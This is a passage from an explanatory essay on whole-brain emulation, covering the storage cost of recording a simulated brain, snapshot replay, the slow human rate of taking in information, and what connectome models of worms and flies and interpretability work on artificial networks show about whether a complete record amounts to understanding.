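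For a whole brain, a grid would take 108 terabytes per simulated second, over 150 times as much as a list that uses 8 bytes for each spike. Each of the 20,000 chips would need 5.4 of its 80 gigabytes for every simulated second it held as a grid, but only about 34 megabytes as a list, so an emulation would probably use lists with generous spare room.

On the embedded board, the main processor and graphics chip share one memory, so the main processor can read the spikes without copying them. But the graphics chip can't cache data in memory that both processors use, and this slowed its neuron updates.

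Knight and colleagues also ran the dopamine model, which has only 1,000 neurons, for a simulated hour. It reached 62 to 72 times real time on the two fastest cards. Although they recorded spikes only in the first and last 50 seconds, the new recording system made the run noticeably faster on all the machines. Each step was so short that switching on the graphics chip's own timers changed the speed, so the team could only time the run as a whole. Controlling the simulation from Python added under 0.2 per cent to the running time of the cortical network on the Titan RTX, but almost 31 per cent to that of the dopamine model, because the fixed overhead per step matters more when steps are short. At S = 1,000 the steps would be so short that an emulated mind's recorder could never stop the simulation. It would have to write to memory while the simulation ran and transfer the data in the background.

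### Recording less

The simplest way to record less data is to sample the neurons. The voltages of one neuron in a thousand come to 3.4 terabytes per simulated second, which Aurora could store at up to about S = 9. But each neuron receives input from more than a thousand others, so a random sample of that size would include, on average, only about one of each neuron's inputs, and the record would show that a neuron fired but rarely why. Recording every neuron in a small circuit works better if the researcher already knows which circuit matters.

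Sampling short stretches of time can also mislead. A study cited by Senk and colleagues found that the test network's particular pattern of correlations between neurons appeared only in runs considerably longer than the standard check uses.

Another approach is to start recording when something interesting happens. GeNN already lets a modeller write a condition to test during the run and code to execute whenever it is true. Knight and colleagues used this to update synapses when dopamine arrived, and a similar test could start a recorder. Because the causes of an event come before it, the recorder can keep the last few seconds in a continually overwritten buffer and save the buffer when the event occurs. Ten seconds of a whole brain's spikes come to 6.9 terabytes, less than half a per cent of the memory on 20,000 H100s. A tenth of a second of voltages would need a fifth of the GPUs' total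 memory.

A program can also analyse the data on the chips that produce it and send away only the results. The average firing rate of every group of 1,000 neurons, calculated every 10 milliseconds, takes up 34 gigabytes per simulated second, a twentieth as much as the spikes. In 2015, *Integrating Visualizations into Modeling NEST Simulations* described plans for tools that would let researchers inspect a network while NEST was still computing it and highlight the differences between two runs. The second tool would suit a mind comparing a copy in which it had silenced some neurons with an unaltered copy. But someone has to choose any summary in advance, and nobody can recover the individual spikes from the averages if a different question comes up later.

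### Snapshots and replay

A digital simulation can repeat exactly the same steps if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. So its operators don't have to decide beforehand what to record. They can save snapshots and, when a question comes up, rerun the simulation from the nearest earlier one and record whatever they missed.

A snapshot consists mostly of synaptic strengths, which take 0.4 petabytes at 4 bytes each. The wiring needs saving only once if it doesn't change. The neurons' voltages and input currents add 0.7 terabytes. The snapshot must also include the spikes that have left one neuron and not yet reached the next. In CerebroSim's human-scale model the longest delay is 354 steps, or about 35 milliseconds, so these spikes would come to some 24 gigabytes. Without them, the brain's activity would be disturbed when the simulation restarted. Simulations that start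 from an invented state have a similar problem, so Kurth and colleagues discard the first 0.1 seconds of simulated time.

Aurora would take about 13 seconds to write such a snapshot and could hold 575 of them. A snapshot with the more detailed synapses in the 2026 hardware estimate would need up to 3.5 petabytes, which would take about two minutes to write. Even this larger snapshot is only about as big as a recording of the voltages over one simulated second.

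With one snapshot per simulated hour, anyone could find the voltage of any neuron at any moment by rerunning at most an hour of the simulation, which takes three minutes at S = 20. Several machines could rerun different hours at once, though each would need enough chips to hold the whole brain.

Exact replay needs a record of each outside input and the step at which it arrived. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the human senses gather about 10^9 bits per second. That is 125 megabytes per second, less than 1/5,000 of the data rate for the spikes. If the mind lives in a simulated world, its snapshot can include that world, and only messages from outside it need to be saved.

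Many models use random numbers, for example to imitate background activity, and a replay has to reproduce these too. Computers usually produce them with a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed, so the operators only have to save the seed and the position reached in the sequence. But if each processor has its own sequence, a replay on a different number of processors will give the numbers to different neurons. Programmers can prevent this by giving each neuron its own sequence.

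The order of arithmetic also matters, because computers round their results. A 4-byte floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, the answer is 1. A simulator may add up the strengths of many synapses for the same neuron in the same step, and their order can depend on which processor's message arrived first.

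Brains are probably chaotic, so these tiny differences would grow. If a difference of one part in ten million doubled every 10 milliseconds, it would be as large as the signal itself within a quarter of a second. A program can avoid the differences by sorting the spikes before adding them, which takes time, or by storing strengths as whole numbers, whose sum doesn't depend on the order.

Old snapshots might also outlast the machines that can replay them. Senk and colleagues found it hard to run versions of NEST that were only a few years old on recent computers. A new chip or software version might also round differently, making the replay inexact. The operators can check for this by recording all the spikes during the original run, which takes comparatively little storage, and comparing them with the spikes in the replay. The first mismatch shows when the runs diverged.

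A complete list of spikes also allows a replay that takes less computation, because one neuron can be simulated without the rest of the brain. To compute a point neuron's voltage over one second, a program needs only the neuron's starting state, the strengths and delays of its thousand or so synapses, and the firing times of the neurons that send it input. A laptop could do this. Small rounding errors don't grow, because the neuron's voltage keeps decaying towards its resting value and its output no longer feeds back into the network. So for a model made of point neurons, almost all of the 3.4 petabytes of voltages can be recomputed from a snapshot and 0.69 terabytes of spikes.

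Analog hardware such as BrainScaleS can't replay a run exactly. Heat disturbs the voltages in its circuits at random, and no random seed can reproduce the disturbances. Operators also can't save and restore the exact state, because voltages can be measured and reset only with limited precision. A second run from nearly the same state would soon diverge from the first, so operators couldn't use it to recover details they had failed to record. It could still show how often something tends to happen, but not why the mind had a particular thought at a particular moment.

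### Whether watching changes the run

Reading a number from memory doesn't change it, whereas inserting electrodes into living tissue damages some of the tissue. If the machine waits for every step to finish before starting the next, the emulated mind can't notice the delay that recording adds.

Recording can change a simulation even on a digital machine. If it changes the order in which spikes reach a processor, and the program doesn't add them in a fixed order, the recorded run will drift away from an unrecorded one. The recorded run should be just as accurate, but a researcher comparing the two spike by spike could wrongly attribute the differences to something other than the recording. A machine that drops spikes when it falls behind may also drop more while recording.

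The slowdown would also affect a mind that talks to people outside, because their answers would reach its brain at an earlier step of the simulation. On analog hardware, the measuring circuit can disturb the voltage it measures. A mind that reads its own record while running changes its activity by thinking about what it reads (see *What a mind can and cannot learn by studying itself*).

### How much of the record a mind can take in

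Replaying the simulation makes it possible to find almost any number in it. But to understand itself from those numbers, the emulated mind has to take them in, and people do that very slowly.

The Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They count how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task, and take the base-2 logarithm. Psychologists have measured behaviour this way since the early 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes Hick's 1952 finding that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, so that people gain information at a constant rate.

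An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which suggests that they depend on this predictability. Meister explained the rate in an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, by saying that in the next second the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters, which is close to 2^10.

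Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits people. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It could have been in any of about 2^65 arrangements, so he or she took in 11.8 bits per second. Memory champions reach almost 18 bits per second when they learn the order of a shuffled pack of cards, and about 5 when they memorise strings of binary digits.

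Zheng and Meister didn't run these tests. Zheng told Caltech Magazine, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that she began searching the literature because she didn't believe the figure of 10 bits per second. Their table also lists faster activities, with 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so the round figure of 10 could be several times too low for a mind reading about itself.

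Some critics think the figure leaves out most of what brains do. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals that control the body, though he accepted it for conscious tasks. In 2025 he and a colleague published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates that describing a person's posture alone, ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second for 14 groups of joints with ten positions each. Angle writes for a company that makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in high data rates.

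Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all the measurements come from people doing fixed tasks with their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Jiang doubts that such a stream could run orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain pace, but considers the question open.

Zheng and Meister answer the related objection that people may absorb much more than they can report. They discuss kittens raised in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself as a result. Even if the kittens learned the new range of angles perfectly, they gained only about two bits from the experience.

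The objection about posture matters little here, because balancing doesn't help anyone understand a table of voltages. A faster inner stream could help only if the data reached it, and the tests of reading and memory suggest the data would reach it slowly. Here is how long a mind would need, at 10 bits per second, to attend to one second of its own activity.

| Record of one simulated second | Size in bits | Subjective time to take it in |
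|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strengths, every step | 3.2 × 10^19 | 100 billion years |
| Neuron voltages, every step | 2.8 × 10^16 | 87 million years |
| Spikes, 8 bytes each | 5.5 × 10^12 | 17,000 years |
| Spikes, 2 bits each | 1.7 × 10^11 | 545 years |

The first three rows count bits of storage, which exaggerates how much there is to learn, because a voltage is usually close to its value one step earlier. The last row uses Zheng and Meister's figure of about 2 bits of information per spike, which comes from measurements on neurons of many species. This is probably the fairest of the four estimates, although neurons that do similar things carry overlapping information, so the true figure could be much lower. At 2 bits per spike, a mind that takes in 50 bits per second would still need more than a century to attend to one second of the recording.

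Running faster doesn't help a mind catch up with itself. If the brain produces D bits per simulated second and the mind takes in r bits per subjective second, then

time needed to read a recording ÷ length of the recording = (D × S) ÷ (r × S) = D ÷ r

The speedup S cancels because the same brain produces the data and reads it. At 2 bits per spike, it produces data about 17 billion times faster than it can read it, whatever the speed. A mind that spent a subjective century doing nothing but reading would get through less than a fifth of a second of its own spikes.

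Running the emulation faster shortens the wait for people outside it. The 545 years would take 199 days at S = 1,000 and less than five hours at S = 1,000,000. The 87 million years for the voltages would still take 87 calendar years at S = 1,000,000.

Meister told Scientific American that the slowness of human thought would be less of a puzzle if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, which they can't. An emulated mind could divide the reading among 545 copies of itself, giving each a year's worth of reading from the same recorded second. But each copy would know only its own share, and the copies would have to explain their findings to one another at the same slow rate.

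A mind looking at a wall covered with its own activity could have the impression of seeing all of it, so showing the data as a picture would probably seem to solve the problem. Zheng and Meister discuss this illusion, which psychologists call subjective inflation. People feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail, but they see detail and colour poorly a few degrees from the centre of their gaze, and they can report little about what they weren't attending to.

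In a subjective year without sleep or distraction, a mind could take in about 39 megabytes. Recording the spikes from the square millimetre of cortex in the standard test network fills that much storage in 20 simulated seconds. So programs would have to process most of the recording and give the mind short summaries (see *Why a complete record is not yet an explanation*). How much a mind learns from a short summary depends on what it already knows. Jiang notes that a few words can convey a great deal between people who share a language and a history, because the words only have to point to what the listener already knows. An emulated mind with a good theory of its own brain could learn a lot from a few bits about it, but it wouldn't have such a theory at the start.

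## Why a complete record is not yet an explanation

An emulated mind could run a copy of itself, record any part of it, and repeat the run as often as it liked. Researchers disagree about how much of this would count as understanding. They have proposed several tests for it, and the mind would pass one almost immediately but might never pass a different one.

### What would count as understanding

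Predicting its own reactions is the easiest test of whether an emulated mind understands itself. A mind that wants to know how it would react to bad news can start a copy from a snapshot, give the copy the news, and watch. The prediction should be good, but it takes as much computing as the reaction itself and doesn't explain it. A mind that is afraid of dogs could show dogs to a thousand copies of itself and see that they are afraid too, without learning why.

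A harder test is whether the description can be made shorter. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with games in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three simple rules never loses. People have long tried to reduce Go to rules in the same way and have mostly failed, because any short list leaves out many other rules that would improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording think meaningful understanding needs a compact description, since people can vary a compact idea and apply it to new problems.

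Understanding can also be defined as knowing which change has which effect. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, trace this test to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. By Lazebnik's standard, someone understands a system if they can repair a broken one. A related standard in neuroscience is to describe a part of the brain so exactly that an artificial part could replace it. The builders of an emulation could meet this second standard without meeting Lazebnik's. They would have replaced every neuron with an artificial one, but still might not know how to fix a bad memory.

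The neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio separated three levels at which someone can explain a system: computational, algorithmic and implementation. For a shop till, the computational level is the task of adding up prices, the algorithmic level is the procedure of adding digits from right to left and carrying, and the implementation level is the transistors that switch on and off. A complete record of an emulated brain describes only the implementation, so someone still has to work out what tasks the brain performs and what procedures it uses.

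### Turing's Wager

In 1950 Alan Turing gave a reason to think that nobody could work out a program from its behaviour. He had written a program for the computer at Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a 16-digit number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its reply to an untried number, and suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time to try. Later writers named the argument Turing's Wager and applied it to the brain, reasoning that if a thousand years isn't enough for a tiny program, it can't be enough for something far more complicated.

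The arithmetic supports Turing's claim. Trying all 10^16 possible inputs at two seconds each would take about 630 million years, so a thousand years of questions would cover one input in 630,000. Even a machine running a million times faster would need more than six centuries to try them all.

The difficulty disappears for anyone who can read the machine's memory. If they know what each instruction does, they can copy the 1,000 units of storage, run the program elsewhere and get every reply right without asking any questions. Some neuroscientists have hoped that brain imaging would provide this kind of access to brains, but others think this hope is unjustified. An emulated mind would have much better access to its own workings than any scanner could give, so Turing's Wager would not stop it from predicting itself.

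But Turing's program was so small that a copy of it was already a short description. The synaptic strengths of an emulated human brain fill 0.4 petabytes, which would take about 10 million subjective years to read at 10 bits per second. An emulated mind with access to its own workings wouldn't have to infer its program, but it would have to find a shorter explanation of it.

### A chip whose design is known

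Jonas and Kording wanted to check whether the usual methods of neuroscience would find the right answer, so they chose a complex system that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The simulator produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

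Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, a decoder circuit turns the instruction into control signals, and an arithmetic unit combines numbers held in small stores called registers. One register, the accumulator, collects the results. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor as a neuron and each switch from off to on as a spike. One of their methods, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one region helps predict future activity in another.

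| Method | What it found | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", such as those that store data and those that control registers | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing transistors one at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and the other 385 stopped one or two | No transistor is for a particular game; each helps with a simple function such as adding |
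| Comparing activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to certain brightness levels | Those examined had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs looked almost independent, but the whole group was coordinated | The pattern resembles the one in brains and reveals little about function |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differed by region, much like brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
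| Granger causality between regions | Correct links from decoder to status bits and from registers to accumulator | Linked two independent parts of the decoder, and missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall* |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the read-write signal | Correct, but little help in explaining how the chip computes |

The chip can be explained in an undergraduate course, so the methods failed even though an explanation existed. More data would not have helped, because the data were already complete.

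The test was in some ways harder than the one an emulated mind would face. Jonas and Kording recorded the chip only while it started up the games, because the simulator was too slow to play them. They point out that removing transistors might have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. An emulated mind could arrange that by cutting a small circuit out of a copy, feeding it chosen inputs, and checking whether the outputs looked like sums, comparisons or something else. Jonas and Kording also used standard methods, which they describe as "classic", and newer ones might do better.

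Still, the chip is much simpler than a brain. Its transistors are all alike and it has no randomness, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Jonas and Kording think that testing a theory about such a system is fairly easy once somebody has thought of the right one. Their analyses did not suggest the idea of an instruction, which a person needs to make sense of the rest. Extra subjective time would help if finding the right idea takes long thought. It would help less if the idea depends on somebody having built similar machines, as engineers had before anyone analysed this chip.

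### What the worm's wiring left out

Biologists have had the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986. This makes it the longest-running test of whether a map of a nervous system is enough to reproduce what the animal does. So far the map has not been enough. Zanichelli and colleagues describe OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in about 2011 and can now simulate basic crawling, with signals that pass from the simulated neurons to the body but not back. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 of the neurons, includes that feedback and makes a simulated worm zigzag toward an attractive chemical. Its builders could check their neuron models against electrical recordings from only five cells, and estimated the rest by grouping similar neurons.

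The main reason seems to be missing information. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram would not have predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act far from any synapse. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation includes them. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on worm emulation, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

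This is a problem for the people who would build an emulation. By the time an emulated mind existed, somebody would have solved it or worked around it, so the worm's history is better evidence of when such a mind might arrive than of what it could learn from its own record.

In another worm project, researchers trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each animal's brain activity from its recent past. The best networks could predict about 20 seconds ahead, and the researchers estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would take roughly 30 times as much data, or about 8,400 worms. A network like this could become very good at prediction without explaining anything about the worm, because its internal parts don't correspond to the worm's neurons.

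### Flies in a computer

Work on the fruit fly has produced better results. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modeled the adult fly's central brain from its connectome, using about 127,400 point neurons with the same threshold and time constants. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, and made it positive or negative depending on the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter. That constant was the only number they had to adjust.

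The team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and found that the activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to eat. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs when they shuffled the connection strengths at random. They then activated and silenced the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time. In the model, 47 of them could drive MN9 by themselves, and for 14 of these, silencing the neuron also noticeably weakened MN9's firing.

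The team could test many of these predictions on living flies by using light to switch neurons on or off. In a test of 106 cell types, the model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It missed four others that also did. Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent were correct. The figure drops to 84 per cent without the test of 106 cell types, where most types did nothing and "no response" was usually a safe guess.

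The errors had identifiable causes. The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. So the model could not reproduce the effect of a cell type the team named Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Usnea, another cell type, seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

One result comes close to the kind of explanation a self-studying mind would want. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antenna connect to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses excited that cell strongly, and recordings from real flies showed the same pattern. Shiu and colleagues found three neurons, probably inhibitory, that the weaker group also activates and that connect to the same cell. When they silenced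 these three neurons in the model, the weaker group was able to excite the cell. Nobody had yet confirmed the silencing result in a fly, but the team had reached an explanation that a person can understand by experimenting on a complete model.

They had advantages that a human emulation would lack. Biologists already knew which neurons sense sugar, which ones move the proboscis, and roughly what happens in between. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge is to do the same for a whole brain, where nobody knows exactly what most of the circuits do. Flies are also unusually alike. Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a fly's wiring largely determines what its circuits do, whereas in the mammalian cortex much of that depends on learning.

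Wiring can suggest what neurons do before anyone runs a simulation. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system to predict that they detect the orientation of edges. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that small, largely independent groups of neurons best account for the fly's brain activity. If a human brain divided up in a similar way, a mind could study itself one piece at a time. But the same paper notes that other researchers have found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly, and only experiments that disturb the living brain can settle how far signals spread.

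### One wiring, several mechanisms

Matching both the wiring and the behaviour of a brain may not be enough to settle how it works. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but cells of the same type share their properties, which leaves only 734 unknown numbers. The team set these by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity, and then compared its neurons with those in 26 earlier studies.

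Most of the comparisons came out well. The models that did best on the task, taken together, correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds to light getting brighter or darker. One exception was the cell type Tm4, whose response to brief flashes the model predicted the wrong way round.

The team trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task. The models fell into three groups, which differed in how a cell type called T4c responded to motion. In one group T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In another it responded to downward motion, and in the third to no particular direction. The downward models made only about 0.4 per cent more errors on the task than the upward ones. In the downward models, two other cell types that inhibit T4c from either side had swapped roles.

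If modellers adjusted an emulation's unknown numbers until it behaved correctly, they could get the mechanism wrong in the same way. The emulated mind might then describe its own workings accurately but be mistaken about how the original brain produced the same behaviour. Recordings can rule out wrong mechanisms. Lappalainen and colleagues found that knowing the direction T4c prefers was enough to pick out the models in which the two other cell types were also right.

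Behaviour alone is a weaker guide. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected the brain model of Shiu and colleagues and the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues to a simulated fly body with 87 joints. The virtual fly walked towards food, groomed itself and ate. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain steered the body, the team chose by hand how strongly each one acted, and separate programs trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The visual system was "decorative", meaning it hardly affected what the fly did.

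Two weeks later, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed what can go wrong with such demonstrations. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them, and the combination could walk. Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the motion-detection study, said that a random network might also walk if connected to a fly body the way Eon did it. Philip Shiu, who leads engineering at Eon, largely accepted that the virtual fly was not a full copy of a fly. Mineault makes a similar criticism of the amateur demos that followed a new fly connectome in 2026. In one, a simulated fly brain plays the video game *Beat Saber*, but its maker had trained it on a single track and it made little use of its visual input.

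An emulated mind would run into the same problem whenever it tested a theory about itself. If it replaced part of a copy with a simpler circuit and the copy still talked normally, the rest of the brain or the training might be the reason. It would need to compare that copy with one that had a random circuit in the same place.

### Artificial networks with nothing hidden

Researchers have the kind of access to artificial neural networks that an emulated mind would have to its own workings. They can read every weight (the equivalent of a synaptic strength) and every activation (how active each unit is), change any of them, and run the network again. Lillicrap and Kording used these networks as their main example. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand that code well. But what the network learns in training is stored in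 millions of weights, and in 2019 nobody could explain how it told a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights.

One suggestion is that a trained network may be hard to explain briefly more because the world is complicated than because of the network itself. Adults know that balloons can be rubber or foil, that clowns hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. None of this follows from a simpler rule, so any system that knows it must store it. When this suggestion was made, engineers who tried to shrink a network trained on a standard set of photographs could not easily get below about 100,000 numbers, and people could not understand even the small versions.

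Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest studying how a brain learns rather than what it has learned. Human DNA holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, and only a small part of that can concern the brain. An emulated brain's synaptic strengths take up about 500,000 times as many bits as the whole genome. If the builders included working rules for learning, the emulated mind's program would contain them, probably in readable form. The mind could come to understand how people acquire fears without being able to say much about how its own fear of dogs is stored.

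Many neuroscientists hope for a useful level of description in between, as temperature and pressure summarise a gas without listing its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt this will work for complicated behaviour, because gas atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, while each neuron may be unique and its state can depend on events long ago. Some networks do have compact descriptions. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions, so six numbers describe it almost completely at any moment. But that network was built with simple connections and did not have to remember particular things.

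*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network appears to memorise its training examples for a long time and then suddenly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at this point, which suggests that it has replaced many stored examples with something shorter. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail what one such network had learned. It added numbers on a clock with 113 hours by turning each number into an angle and combining the angles. They confirmed this by removing parts of the network and checking that it behaved as their account implied. Their account passes all the tests of understanding, but it covers only a very small task.

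Large language models have been harder to explain. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. Some of its internal features estimated the sum while others worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

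In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning away from seeking a full explanation, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work meant to produce results within 18 months. The team was having more success turning a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. So after years of complete access to its models, one of the field's leading groups has useful translations but only partial explanations. In 2025 *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* described the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it had many intriguing results but no agreed framework for them.

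Brains could be harder or easier to explain than artificial networks. Researchers can record everything that happens while a network trains, and train it again, but nobody will have recorded the childhood that shaped an emulated mind's synapses. A brain also has many kinds of parts and changes as it works, whereas an artificial network's units mostly follow one formula and its weights usually stay fixed while it answers a question. But Lillicrap and Kording allow that brains may be noisier or more clearly divided into modules, which could make them easier to explain.

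### Would the builders have to understand it first?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's algorithms bear on AI safety, thinks the emulation proposal may have the order of events wrong. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes imagines two versions of a program that runs a human mind. The first is a vast list, which records, for example, that neuron number 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron number 935783951 through a certain type of synapse. The second looks like ordinary machine-learning software, with readable learning algorithms and variables that have names like "value function". Emulation would produce the list if people could copy a brain without understanding it, as Hanson expects. Byrnes thinks they can't, and that the readable version will have to come first.

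A complete record doesn't show which details matter, and nobody can tell without knowing what the details are for. Byrnes gives the example of the neurons that release oxytocin during breastfeeding, which fire together in bursts every few minutes. Researchers took about twenty years to explain how, although they knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. Part of the answer was that the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as inputs. In another example, rats and people learn to avoid a food that made them sick hours later. This learning seems to depend on chemical changes that last three to eight hours in certain neurons, so someone who tested those neurons for a few seconds at a time would get data that made no sense.

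Advocates of copying usually assume that components are easier to describe than circuits, because there are few kinds of component and a great many circuits. Byrnes doubts this because the brain has many strange components, and its design can't have more than hundreds or a few thousand working parts, since only about 20,000 genes have to specify the whole body, including the brain.

Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, answers that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work for this reason. The fly results give some support to both Hanson and Byrnes. A model with only one adjustable number got most of its predictions about feeding right, which is more than Byrnes's examples would suggest. But the model failed on neuropeptides and background inhibition, the kind of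 detail Byrnes warns about, and feeding is a far simpler behaviour than research.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed skipping both routes. Engineers could film a mouse in great detail, train a large artificial network to control a simulated mouse in the same way, and later train a second network to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. This would need hardly any neuroscience. But it would produce a simulation, not an emulation, and the digital sphinx suggests it would be hard to tell from the mouse's movements whether its internal workings were right. A mind made this way would have the same trouble explaining itself as any other trained network.

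The disagreement affects how much a fast mind would have left to discover about how it works. If Byrnes is right, people will have done most of that work at normal speed before the first emulated mind wakes up. If Hanson is right, the mind will start with the list. Even Byrnes's readable program would leave much unexplained, because a particular person's memories, beliefs and desires would still be stored in what Byrnes calls "giant illegible databases of numbers".

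### Letting a program read the record

An emulated mind would have to leave most of the reading of its record to software. In 2023 OpenAI tested a simple way to do this on GPT-2, a small language model with 307,200 neurons. The researchers showed GPT-4, a much larger model, pieces of text that made a neuron active, and asked it to describe briefly what the neuron responded to. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and had it guess how active the neuron would be on other text. The closer the guesses came to the real activity, the higher the description scored. Most descriptions scored poorly, and about 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Current tools are much better, but the scoring method is still useful because it tests a description by what someone could predict from it.

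Even if the descriptions were good, there would be too many to read. If each is ten words long, or about 60 bits, it takes six seconds of attention at 10 bits per second. Reading one for every neuron in a human brain would take about 16,000 subjective years. One for every thousand neurons would take 16 years, and one for every million about six days. The tool can shorten the reading to fit whatever time the mind has, but each reduction discards detail, and the tool determines which detail is lost. A summary might describe a million neurons as dealing with faces and leave out the few hundred that make one particular face frightening.

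The mind could test an analysis tool by making changes whose effects it already knows. It might weaken a known set of synapses in a copy, or add a small circuit that does a simple sum, and see whether the tool detects the change. Jonas and Kording similarly recommended testing neuroscience methods on systems with known designs before trusting them on brains. A tool could pass many such tests and still miss a mechanism that nobody had thought to test for.

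Passing those tests would justify trusting the tool, but the mind could trust it without understanding its own design. A mathematician who relies on a computer to check a proof may likewise know that a theorem is true without knowing why. The mind would understand its design if it could use a description to work out for itself what an untried change would do, and then confirm the prediction by running the copy. If it had to ask the tool about each change, it could still make useful repairs. Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that people will never understand a large trained network but that a more capable AI could. In that case the work would go at the AI's pace, and running the emulated mind faster would mainly shorten the time it spent asking questions.

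## What a mind can and cannot learn by studying itself

An emulated mind could study itself in three ways. It could introspect, noticing its own thoughts and feelings as everyone does. It could watch readings from its own simulation while it was thinking. Or it could save a snapshot of itself and then examine the snapshot or run a copy from it, much as an outside scientist would. There are proven limits on what any system can know about itself, but they restrict some of these methods far more than others.

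### People's mistakes about their own reasons

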